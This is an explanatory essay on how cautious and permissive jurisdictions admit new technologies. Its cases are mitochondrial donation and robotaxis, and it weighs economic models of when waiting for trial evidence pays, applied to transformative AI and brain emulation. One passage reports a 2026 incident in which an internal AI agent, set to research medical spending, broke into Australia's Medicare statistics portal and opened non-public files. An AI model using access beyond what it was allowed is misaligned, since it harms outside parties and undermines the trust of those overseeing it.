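# Cautious and permissive countries: how societies might admit transformative AI or brain emulation, and what follows for growth, conflict and the long run

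## What are the two ways of letting in a new technology?

Some governments admit a new technology in steps, checking the results of each step before taking the next. Others let people buy and use it from the start and deal with problems as they arise. The same drug, vehicle or program can therefore be common in one country and illegal in its neighbor. The choice affects who benefits first and who bears the early harms, and for some technologies it may affect how rich and powerful a country becomes.

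Suppose two neighbouring countries gain access to a machine that can do most of a nurse's work. In the first country, the health ministry commissions a report from a panel of doctors, engineers and lawyers, which recommends a trial. The ministry licenses three hospitals to run forty machines for two years, on condition that they record every fault and injury. The published results show that the machines do well with most patients but badly with people who have dementia, so the ministry extends the licence to all hospitals, except for their dementia wards, and sets a date to review the decision. In the second country, no law mentions such machines. Firms sell them to hospitals and families as soon as they come out, and two years later a hundred thousand are in use. People there learn about the problem with dementia patients through injuries and lawsuits.

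*Staged admission* means letting a technology in step by step, with each step based on evidence from trials and official reports. *Permissive early adoption* means allowing wide use before such evidence exists, with few special rules. Both kinds of country end up with evidence, and the permissive kind may well end up with more, but it gets that evidence after wide use has begun.

Ordinary law still applies to a new technology when a government writes few or no special rules for it. Adam Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, lists product liability, suits over defective design, class actions, recalls, and cases against deceptive practices. Nearly all of these apply after the product has reached people.

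States, cities and special economic zones often set their own rules, as countries do, and any territory with that power is called a *jurisdiction*. A cautious jurisdiction practises staged admission or a ban, and a permissive one practises permissive early adoption. Staged admission and a ban both hold back wide use, but a ban that also covers trials produces no evidence that could later justify lifting it.

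### The tools of staged admission

Cautious governments rely on a few tools, usually several at once. An *expert report* gathers what people already know about a technology before the government makes a decision. A *trial*, or pilot, is small-scale use in a set place for a set time, while someone measures the results. A *licence* gives a particular holder permission on certain conditions, and the authority that grants it can widen, narrow or revoke it. A *moratorium* is a halt that, unlike a ban, has a planned end, such as a date or the publication of a report.

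Singapore's treatment of driverless cars shows how these parts work together. In February 2018, according to the consultancy Deloitte, Singapore amended its Road Traffic Act to let the transport ministry decide where and when trials could take place, what standards the vehicles had to meet and what data the testers had to report. The duty to report is easy to overlook, but it distinguishes a trial from a small launch.

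A *regulatory sandbox* is a newer device that lets a firm try out its product for a limited period under a regulator's supervision, often with real customers, while the regulator explains or relaxes some of the rules. *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies* (de Andrade, Anttila and colleagues, 2023) examines six experiments in governing new technology, including drone rules in Rwanda and a testbed in Melbourne. It concludes that sandboxes tend to focus too heavily on whether a product complies with existing law, and gives a Maltese scheme as an example. A regulator who checks only for compliance learns little about whether the law needs changing. The study found signs of improvement in Colombia, where the authorities had begun to use a sandbox to inform future rules.

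The same study covers the *sunset clause*, under which a rule lapses on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. De Andrade and colleagues judge that governments have been slow to adopt such tools and have tended to use them only after the critical stage of innovation had passed.

### A range, and three separate decisions

Few governments are entirely cautious or entirely permissive. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes three ways that local authorities in Virginia responded when rental electric scooters arrived in 2018. Richmond, Norfolk and Roanoke banned the scooters, then negotiated terms for letting them operate. Other places accepted them and wrote rules while people were already riding. Still others designed a pilot to introduce them. Toronto was more cautious than any of these. A committee there voted against joining even a pilot, the trade publication Automotive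 World reported, and the city council asked the federal transport department for common standards on safety, testing and accessibility before it would reconsider.

Scooters are a minor technology and weak evidence about AI. But they show that a place can start near one end and finish near the other, so "cautious" describes a decision at a particular time better than it describes a country.

Some proposals for AI also combine features of both paths. The policy paper *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while they build the ability to regulate competently later, if the need becomes clear. Its early steps include reporting and transparency requirements and powers to gather information. Under this plan, wide use would go ahead, much as in a permissive country, but officials would collect evidence from the start.

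Allowing a technology involves at least three decisions: whether laboratories may build and test it, whether firms may sell it, and whether people in general may use it, where and for what. A government can decide each differently, and treating them as one decision causes much confusion. Singapore's amendment dealt with road trials, which come before any sale to the public. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act, which Deloitte discusses alongside it, clarified insurance and liability for self-driving vehicles, which become pressing once ordinary people use them.

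A country that permits research but forbids use keeps its engineers and could change its policy quickly. A country that forbids research but permits use can import the finished product, and may end up with most of the benefit but little of the know-how. A firm can also run software internally without selling it, which a rule about sales would not cover. A claim that a country "banned" a technology or "let it in" therefore means little unless it specifies whether the law covered research, sale or use.

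### Why governments find the choice hard

The choice involves a problem that scholars call the *Collingridge dilemma*, after David Collingridge, who set it out in 1980. The effects of a technology are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and by the time they are clear, it has become hard to change. In the permissive country of the example, a hundred thousand nursing machines are at work after two years. If hospitals have closed their nursing schools by then, a minister who wants to withdraw the machines has nobody to replace them.

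The law article *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) describes a version of the same problem for regulators. When they first hear of a technology, the information they need does not yet exist. By the time it does, regulation may no longer be politically feasible, because firms and users have come to depend on things as they are.

Staged admission is meant to reveal a technology's effects while change is still easy. One weakness is that some effects appear only at full scale. A small trial can reveal that a machine injures patients, but not what happens to nurses' wages, or to nursing as a career, when every hospital has one. The other weakness is that the method works only if officials come back and take the next step. If nobody revisits a narrow first licence, it in effect bans everything outside it. Thierer, who is sceptical of detailed regulation, cites a 2017 survey which found that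 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated and 17 percent had been updated only once, though those figures don't show how many of the rules needed changing.

The wider difficulty is that technology moves faster than governments can follow, which Thierer calls the pacing problem. According to notes on AI policy published by Princeton University (2025), a society can respond by either slowing innovation or adapting its laws and social norms faster. Moratoria slow innovation, while sandboxes could speed up adaptation if regulators use what they learn to change the rules.

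There are two general approaches to such cases. Under the *precautionary principle*, a government need not wait for proof before restricting an activity that might cause serious or irreversible harm. In strong versions, whoever wants to introduce a technology has to show that it is safe. Under *permissionless innovation*, people may by default try new things without asking first, and whoever wants to stop them has to show the harm. The two approaches differ less in practice than in principle. Thierer leans towards openness, yet he accepts that precaution is most justifiable when harms are highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and he wants more urgent attention to risks that threaten human existence. Much of the disagreement over any given technology is about whether its risks are of this kind.

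Neither attitude matches one of the two paths exactly. Someone who believes in precaution may want a permanent ban, whereas staged admission aims to let the technology in if the evidence is good. Permissive early adoption often involves no philosophy at all. The first scooters in Richmond, for example, were legal because no rule explicitly restricted them.

### Transformative AI and brain emulation

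*Transformative AI* is AI whose economic and social effects are as large as those of the industrial revolution. *Radical Optionality* uses nearly the same definition but also allows for larger effects. The definition specifies a system's effects, not how it works. This creates a difficulty for a government that wants to proceed in stages, because a trial can measure what a particular system does, but nobody can confirm that the system is transformative until its use has spread.

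A *brain emulation*, also called an upload or an em, is software that copies the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act like that person. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) tried to work out in detail what a society full of ems would be like. In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compared the idea with a common technique for running old programs on new computers. A programmer can study what the old program does and write a replacement, or she can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one and doesn't require her to understand the program.

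Hanson said that doing this for brains would require cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and models of how each kind of brain cell processes signals. None of these was good enough when he spoke, though he thought they probably would be within roughly a century. Others have doubted this. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a mostly admiring essay, pointed to repeated failures to simulate a nematode, a tiny worm with very few neurons.

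Transformative AI and brain emulation belong together here because both could supply labour. Earlier inventions mostly made workers more productive. A power loom multiplied what a weaver could produce, but somebody still had to raise, train and pay the weaver, and no country could double its number of weavers in a month. Software that does the whole job removes that limit. In Slate Star Codex's example of brain emulation, a company with a thousand openings for programmers finds one very able, hard-working programmer and copies her a thousand times. The owner of a sufficiently capable AI model could likewise run as many copies as the hardware allowed.

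The supply of labour would then grow as fast as factories could make computers. Hanson considers this the main reason an em economy would grow faster than today's, and he estimates that output would double every few weeks. He also thinks ems would compete with people in all kinds of work. Ordinary machines are so unlike humans that each is better at some tasks, but ems would be very close substitutes for people. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he argued that if ems were much better at any jobs, they would probably be better at most. Wages would fall to near the cost of the hardware, according to a passage from the book that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib.

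A difference in rules could therefore become a difference in growth. A country that waits five years for a better tractor loses only five years of better harvests. If it waits five years for a technology that multiplies the workforce, its permissive neighbour will have spent those years using new workers to build the hardware for still more workers. But this argument holds only if the software replaces people in most jobs, the permissive country can get the chips and electricity, and the gains stay largely inside its borders. Hanson's scenario also mostly assumes competitive markets with little regulation, so his growth figures describe the permissive end of the range and don't measure how much growth a cautious country would lose.

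Copying also makes staged admission harder to carry out. A trial of forty nursing machines grows only if somebody builds more, whereas a program can be copied freely unless somebody keeps enforcing a limit. Hanson thinks global limits on copying ems would require strong surveillance, which is difficult to manage.

People already argue about present-day AI in these terms. *The state of AI in different countries*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a fear that regulating AI will slow a country down and make it fall behind in an arms race. Many supporters of regulation reply that it is misleading to call this a race, and that rules need not slow progress. Others believe that the United States and its allies are far enough ahead to accept some delay.

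## What has happened when some places ran trials and others did not?

Cautious and permissive governments have dealt with two of the same technologies at roughly the same time. Britain allowed mitochondrial replacement, a fertility treatment, only after years of reviews and a vote in Parliament, and it required separate approval for each patient. Doctors in Mexico and other countries began without such a process. Arizona openly invited self-driving cars, while neighbouring California required permits. The permissive place moved first in both cases, but Mexico gained no lasting lead and Arizona gained only a short one.

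### Mitochondrial replacement

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry 37 genes of their own, which a child normally inherits only from the mother. Mutations in these genes can cause blindness, heart disease or early death. In *mitochondrial replacement*, also called mitochondrial donation, an embryologist removes the nucleus from a donor's egg and replaces it with the mother's, before or after fertilisation. The child gets nearly all of its DNA from its parents and its mitochondria from the donor, so newspapers write about "three-parent babies".

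A few of the mother's mitochondria are always transferred with her nucleus. If they multiply, the child could still fall ill. Before the first births, work on cells and animals had shown that these mitochondria sometimes multiply, but it couldn't show how often this would happen in children.

Britain reviewed mitochondrial donation for several years before allowing it. In 2012 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, concluded that families could ethically use the treatment if research showed it to be acceptably safe and effective. The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), had expert panels review the science in 2011, 2013, 2014 and 2016. In February 2015 the House of Commons voted by 382 to 128 to legalise the treatment and the House of Lords agreed, making Britain the first country to do so (Wellcome, *Mitochondrial donation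 hope born thanks pioneering treatment*).

Clinics still could not begin, because the regulator, the HFEA, waited for the 2016 review before licensing any. It licensed the first, in Newcastle, in March 2017. When a woman's eggs vary in how many mutated mitochondria they carry, doctors can often help her by testing her embryos and choosing one with few. BioNews' *Mitochondrial donation a triumph of scientific innovation and so much more* describes the advice to reserve mitochondrial replacement for women who are unlikely to benefit from embryo testing. The HFEA also assesses every application individually.

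The results came out in two papers in the New England Journal of Medicine in July 2025. McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*, followed women through the health service programme, which opened in 2017 and received 196 referrals. Many of the women withdrew, became pregnant naturally or chose embryo testing instead. Of the clinic's 36 applications for mitochondrial replacement, 32 had been approved and four were awaiting a decision.

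The companion paper, *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025), reported on 22 women whose treatment had reached the stage of fertilising their eggs. Eight became pregnant. Seven of them had given birth to eight babies, including a pair of identical twins, and one was still pregnant. A standard blood test found none of the mother's mutated DNA in five of the babies. In the other three it made up 5, 12 and 16 percent of the mitochondrial DNA, levels that the researchers consider too low to cause disease.

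The two higher figures were a surprise, because the team had tested 62 embryos that were unfit for use and none had more than 3.9 percent. The surgeons had not carried over unusually large amounts of the mothers' cell material in these two cases either. Perhaps the mothers' mitochondria copied themselves faster than the donors', or perhaps they ended up unevenly spread among the cells that became the baby. Britain's cautious rules don't let the clinic test the embryos it transfers, which ruled out one way of finding the cause.

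Five of the eight children had no reported medical problems and one had a urinary infection. Another had a form of infant epilepsy that stopped without treatment. The eighth had high blood fats and an irregular heartbeat, which both responded to treatment. The team then arranged heart checks for every child born through the programme. McFarland and colleagues could not say whether the procedure had caused these conditions. Ordinary IVF raises the risk of heart defects, and the eighth child's mother had had extremely high blood fats during pregnancy.

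Eight children are too few to reveal an uncommon harm. They also cannot show how much disease the treatment prevented, because five of the eight women who became pregnant carried mutations for an inherited form of blindness that many carriers never develop. Hyslop and colleagues describe mitochondrial donation as a way to reduce the risk of disease rather than prevent it.

### The doctors who did not wait

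By the time Newcastle got its licence, a boy conceived with the technique was nearly a year old. His parents, a Jordanian couple, had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disorder of the nervous system. John Zhang, who ran a New York fertility clinic, treated them, and their son was born in April 2016. US law did not allow the procedure, so Zhang's team made the embryo in the United States and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where, he said, "there are no rules." According to Gizmodo's *This Controversial Doctor Wants to Use 'Three-Parent' Embryos to Treat Infertility* (2017), about 5 percent of the embryo's mitochondrial DNA was still defective.

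Zhang published an account after other scientists urged him to. The journal printed a note beside it about the report's weaknesses, including doubts about the child's long-term health. When the boy was a little over a year old, the public had only the clinic's word that he was well.

This family benefited from the speed. Britain's first births became public only in 2023, and an older woman could not have waited that long. But other doctors learned little from one birth except that the procedure could produce a live baby.

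Zhang then turned to a much larger market. MIT Technology Review's *The Fertility Doctor Trying to Commercialize Three-Parent Babies* (2017) reported that his new company, Darwin Life, planned to offer the technique to women aged 42 to 47 as a cure for infertility, for about $100,000, on the theory that young mitochondria would rejuvenate old eggs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected to his promoting the treatment and to the export of embryos, and he took down the company's website, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go*.

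The United States followed neither path. In February 2016 an expert panel urged the FDA to consider trials using only male embryos, since men do not normally pass on their mitochondria, but no such trial went ahead. The ban did not stop an American doctor from performing the treatment elsewhere. Because it kept the treatment out of American clinics, nobody in the country gathered evidence on whether it worked.

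Doctors in Ukraine also used the technique to treat infertile women. BioEdge's *Ethics ignored in ‘3-person embryo’ technique* reported that Valery Zukin, who directed a clinic in Kyiv, had approval from ethics committees but announced two pregnancies before any peer review. Three years later, Mullin's *Controversial ‘3-Parent Baby’ Fertility Technique Fails to Deliver for Older Women* (2019) reported that doctors at a Ukrainian clinic had found that the procedure did not improve the chances of having a baby for women aged 37 and older.

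A permissive country produced this useful finding well before Britain reported its births in detail, but it had little effect on the market. In 2026 an investigation by the journal Nature found clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine still advertising the treatment for infertility, usually citing the theory about ageing eggs. BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation* reports that each embryo transfer costs more than £5,000 and that Nature found no high-quality study to support the practice.

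In Greece, doctors ran a pilot study of mitochondrial replacement with 25 infertile couples, and six children were born. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (刘, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that three of the six women under 36 gave birth, as did three of the 19 aged 36 to 39. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether ordinary IVF would have done as well.

Yet the Greek study may have taught doctors more about safety than any other work outside Britain. In one of the six children, the mother's mitochondrial DNA had risen back to between 40 and 60 percent of the total. Scientific American's *First U.K. Children Are Born Using DNA from Three ‘Parents’* calls this reversal. It was much less alarming in Greece than it would have been in Newcastle, because the Greek women were being treated for infertility, not trying to avoid passing on a mitochondrial disease.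 In effect, the study tested the main danger of the British treatment on children it was unlikely to harm. Hyslop and colleagues cite the case as a reason for longer monitoring.

So permissive countries produced knowledge, and the British team used it. But most of it came from a place where researchers ran a trial, even though the law there did not require Britain's sequence of reviews. Elsewhere, according to the same Chinese article, doctors worry that many children have been born without long-term follow-up, and some harms might not appear until adulthood.

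In *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, Macintosh (2026) argues against so much caution, on the grounds that legal barriers in the United States harm infertile patients. She reads recent studies as showing that mitochondrial replacement can help women with poor eggs and repeated IVF failures. The delays she objects to are real, but her claim about the benefit is weaker because the studies of infertile women were tiny and had no control groups.

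Costa-Borges and Wells (2026), in *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies*, write that recent data continue to raise questions about how reliably the technique prevents disease, its original use. Nuno Costa-Borges led the Greek pilot, so he is not an opponent of the technique.

Mexico moved faster, but Britain has learned more and has the stronger claim to lead in the treatment of mitochondrial disease. Britain's model is spreading. Australia has become the second country to legalise the procedure explicitly and is preparing a national trial, according to UA.News' *New data from the UK raise questions about MRT risks*. But British rules did not stop British patients from seeking treatment abroad. UA.News' *Older women offered experimental MRT*, citing an investigation by the health news site STAT, reports that one couple paid an American company tens of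 thousands of dollars for access to treatment in Albania.

### Self-driving cars

In August 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an executive order telling state agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars on public roads. Companies needed insurance and a licensed driver who could take over, but no special permit. California had required a permit for testing since 2014, along with a report on every collision and a yearly public count of how often each company's software had handed control back to a human or the human had taken over.

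Uber tried to run self-driving cars in San Francisco in December 2016 without a $150 permit. It argued that the rules did not cover its cars, because a person in the driver's seat was watching the road. California revoked the registrations of 16 vehicles, and Uber took them by truck to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time such a car had killed a pedestrian. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major crashes, reported that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. The board also found that the woman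 in the driver's seat had been watching a video on her phone.

The board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for poor safety procedures and for failing to guard against the boredom of supervising a car that mostly drives itself. It criticized Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing and recommended that the state make companies apply for approval with a plan for managing the risks, which would have brought Arizona's rules closer to California's.

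Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and the company soon closed its Arizona programme. Other companies carried on, including Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo had begun testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat near Phoenix in 2017, and in October 2020 it opened a fully driverless taxi service there to the general public.

It is hard to blame Herzberg's death on Arizona's light rules, because California also allowed tests with a human at the wheel, and Uber obtained a permit there in 2017. The same car with the same driver could have been on a road in San Francisco. A permit system that required a safety plan might have caught the problem of bored drivers, but California's main requirements were about reporting, and reports mostly help after something has gone wrong.

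In October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. According to the department, Cruise at first showed officials video that ended before the dragging, and they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this.

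This episode does not clearly favor either system. The permit gave California something it could take away, and losing it hurt Cruise, which stopped its driverless cars across the country within days. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024. But Arizona had stopped Uber faster, with a letter from the governor. California's officials also knew what had happened only when somebody gave them the whole story, which suggests that a duty to report is worth little if the regulator cannot check the reports.

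California's trials left a better public record than Arizona's. The state's yearly counts of handovers to human drivers were a poor measure of safety, since companies counted differently and drove on different roads, but researchers could also read the collision reports. Arizona gained something similar in 2021, when a federal order began to require crash reports from companies in every state. By 2025 Waymo's researchers had compared 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with estimates for human drivers, and found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company was assessing its own product, though outsiders could check part of the work against crash reports filed with the federal government. Since the miles came from several cities under different rules, the result is little help in judging which rules worked better.

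Arizona's lead did not last either. Paid driverless rides began in San Francisco in 2022, less than two years after Waymo opened its Phoenix service to everyone. By the end of 2025, Waymo was running driverless taxis in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It kept its headquarters in California throughout. Arizona residents benefited from getting the rides earlier, but the state did not become the industry's center.

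Other governments show that approval in stages need not be slow. Chinese cities let robotaxi companies test first with a safety driver, then without one, and then offer paid service. The internet company Baidu received permits for fully driverless paid rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022, before San Francisco allowed them at all hours. In Abu Dhabi, the Chinese company WeRide ran trials for several years before starting commercial driverless service in November 2025. Authorities in both countries wanted the technology and pushed it through each stage.

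Other places still held back when a good deal of evidence was available from cities elsewhere. New York State required a human driver, and in early 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a plan to allow limited services outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. Britain passed an Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but did not expect the full system to be in force until 2027.

### How much two famous cases can support

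These cases are a biased sample because people remember them for dramatic events, such as the birth of a baby with three genetic parents, a death in Tempe, or the collapse of a company. Historians rarely write about permissive decisions that turned out fine or pilot schemes that led only to a little-read report. Two cases can show that something is possible, such as a country holding back for years and still leading, but not how often it happens. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose a set of technologies before knowing how each had turned out, and then follow all of them.

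Even within the two cases, the effect of the rules is hard to separate from other local conditions. Phoenix has wide streets and dry weather, and California had most of the engineers. A research group in Newcastle had worked on the technique for years before the law changed. A cautious country without such a group would probably have gained neither the treatment nor the knowledge.

Both technologies also spread slowly for reasons unrelated to law. Each treatment needs a donor, a skilled embryologist and a pregnancy, and each taxi has to be built in a factory and driven in a mapped city. The first place to allow either one therefore could not get very far ahead. The early harm also fell mostly on a few identifiable people in or near that place. With a technology that spreads by copying, or whose accidents cross borders, the first place to allow it might gain or lose far more.

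### Editing embryos

Countries face the same choice over editing human embryos, and the outcome is still open. Editing changes the DNA of an embryo at most a few days old, and a child born from that embryo can pass the change on. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, counts 70 countries whose laws treat this as too dangerous. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

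The tools have improved since then. The older method cuts both strands of the DNA and can cause embryos to lose a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter of the DNA. Two studies published in 2026 used it on human embryos with much greater precision, though scientists told Hunt that large obstacles remained.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a San Francisco company, was working towards the birth of a genetically engineered baby. Its backers include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (Glazer, Long and Marcus 2025, *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*). Katherine Long, one of the reporters, told the California broadcaster KQED that Preventive was exploring other jurisdictions for its research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing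 is legal. Her remark doesn't establish that the Emirates would let anyone start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which is a further step from editing one in a laboratory.

The United States makes the same distinction. No federal statute forbids editing embryos in a laboratory, the Stanford law professor Hank Greely explained in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, though some states have strict laws. The FDA's authority begins when somebody puts an edited embryo into a woman. An American company can therefore do most of the work at home and go abroad only for the last step, as Zhang did when he divided his work between New York and Mexico.

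Cathy Tie, the founder of a second company, Origin Genomics, hopes to persuade the public that the benefits of embryo editing for families with inherited diseases outweigh the risks. She showed reporters around the company's New York laboratory, where scientists test editing tools on stem cells taken from donated embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy* (2026) describes the work as at a very early stage.

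Business Standard (2025) reported that Preventive has raised about $30 million and says it will not begin human trials until it has established that the method is safe. In Britain, a company with a new embryo treatment would have to satisfy a regulator that it was safe, one patient at a time. A country that allowed the births without asking for trial results would let the company decide when the method was safe enough.

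## When is it worth waiting for the results of trials?

A country that waits for trial results forgoes the technology's benefits in the meantime, but it may avoid a mistake that it could not undo. Waiting is worthwhile if the possible harm is large and hard to reverse, the trial is likely to reveal it, and the country would bear enough of it. A small country is the least likely to bear enough of the harm, so it can have good reasons of its own to adopt a technology that the world as a whole would do better to delay.

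### What a country gains by waiting

Economists first worked out the value of waiting in the case of land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that somebody wants to develop. A government that leaves it alone can still build there if it later learns that the wilderness has little value, but one that builds first cannot get the wilderness back if it turns out to have been precious. Leaving the land alone therefore has an extra value, even for a government that does not mind risk.

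Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. *Option value*, the looser and more common term, means the gain from waiting to learn more before making a choice that is hard to undo. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more as its conditions. Delay therefore has no option value for a government that doesn't expect to learn anything.

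Suppose a technology is safe with probability 0.8, in which case it brings a country $10 billion a year. Otherwise it brings no benefit and does irreversible harm of size H. A trial takes three years, harms nobody and shows for certain whether the technology is safe. For simplicity, a benefit in three years' time counts as much as one today.

- Waiting costs the country three years of benefits if the technology is safe, which is 0.8 × 10 × 3 = 24 in expectation.
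- Waiting avoids the harm if the technology is dangerous, which is worth 0.2 × H in expectation.

So waiting is better when 0.2 × H is greater than 24, that is, when H is greater than 120. If H is 200, waiting avoids an expected harm of 40 and loses 24, so the country should wait even though the technology is probably safe. If the country could stop the damage by withdrawing the technology, H would be only the harm done before anyone noticed, and the case for waiting would be weaker.

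### When the harm falls on other countries

Suppose that H is still 200 but the country bears only 30 percent of it. The country still loses 24 by waiting, but the expected harm it avoids for itself is only 0.2 × 60 = 12, so it is 12 better off adopting at once. People elsewhere can expect to lose 28 if it does, so the world as a whole is 16 worse off.

Careful, well-informed officials can agree with every other government about the odds and the size of the harm and still decide not to wait, because they answer to their own voters. With H at 200, a country waits only if it bears more than 60 percent of the harm. If it bears a tenth, H would have to exceed 1,200 before it would wait. A country of five million people has less than a thousandth of the world's population, so it would bear very little of a harm that spread evenly across the world, while much of the profit, tax and employment could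 stay at home. The more countries are in this position, the more likely it is that at least one will adopt.

*Cross-border harm* is damage a technology does to people outside the jurisdiction that allowed it. Mitochondrial replacement caused little of it, since the main danger was to the child, but software can do damage far from where it is run.

In June 2026 an *AI agent*, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. The American company OpenAI was running the agent and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August, after reviewing old training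 and test runs, and emailed the Australian agency in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks later. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information.

The damage was slight, so the incident is weak evidence of how bad such harms could become. But a very cautious Australia would have been just as exposed, because rules about which AI products Australians may buy or use could not have stopped an agent that a foreign company was running internally.

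OpenAI has so far borne little of the harm. According to a report on the news aggregator Head Topics, the agent broke no current law and nobody expects the company to be penalised. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, and acknowledged that they can currently choose whether to do so. In November the government promised an AI regulator with the power to impose large penalties, and a bill in 2027. If Australia can enforce such penalties against foreign companies, they will bear a larger share of the harm they cause there, and that share determined the result in the example above.

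### How fast should use spread?

The example allows only two choices, adopting everywhere now or nowhere for three years. A government can also let a technology into some parts of the economy and keep it out of others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast adoption should proceed when the technology could transform every sector.

In their model each sector can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the better the technology has become, the more damage it does. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. A planner who weighs everybody's gains and losses should let a sector switch once

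extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck

where μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss includes all the later damage and the output that the old technology would have produced.

The planner therefore lets the least dangerous sectors use the technology first and the rest later. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, with an average wait of 20 years for the disaster. They also assume that half the sectors would be stuck with the technology after a disaster, and that damage would run from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the technology should take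 about 40 years to reach every sector if it raises growth from 2 percent a year to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

A better technology should spread more slowly if a disaster would outweigh its benefits. The possible damage grows along with the technology, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. In sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the output, Acemoglu and Lensman find instead that faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

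Another reason for the long delays is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume the new technology is at first no better than the old one, so switching early gains almost nothing. With their own figures, their formula implies that no sector should switch for about 18 years in the slower case or about 9 in the faster one. If the technology were much better from the start, the planner would have a reason to switch sooner. The planner also learns slowly. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated risk has fallen only from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

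The model works only if the new technology's growth rate stays below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4 percent a year in the illustration. It therefore does not apply to an economy that doubles every few weeks, as Hanson imagines for brain emulations. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution, and add that faster adoption could be best if regulators can prevent misuse.

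Unregulated firms in this model adopt the technology too soon because they count only the part of the damage that they would suffer. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation on social media, which could be profitable for the platforms but disastrous for democracy. A national government that counts only damage at home also ignores part of the total, so even a well-informed regulator would let the technology spread faster than the planner would.

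A tax set separately for each sector could correct the firms' choices, but the government would have to know a great deal about each sector. A single tax rate slows adoption in every sector without changing which ones adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a policy they call a sandbox, unlike the supervised product trials that usually go by that name. The government lets sectors with low potential damage use the technology freely and keeps it out of the others until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that whenever firms ignore part of the damage, some policy of this kind does better than leaving them alone.

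### What if people learn only by using it?

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information about the wilderness would arrive whether or not anybody built on it. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly assume that society learns about the danger of AI as time passes, however many sectors use it. They think this is reasonable because people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread.

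The economist Joshua Gans disagrees. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls their assumption "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm comes to light only if people use the technology. His model has two periods, and the chance of spotting a harm in the first equals the technology's use in that period as a share of full use.

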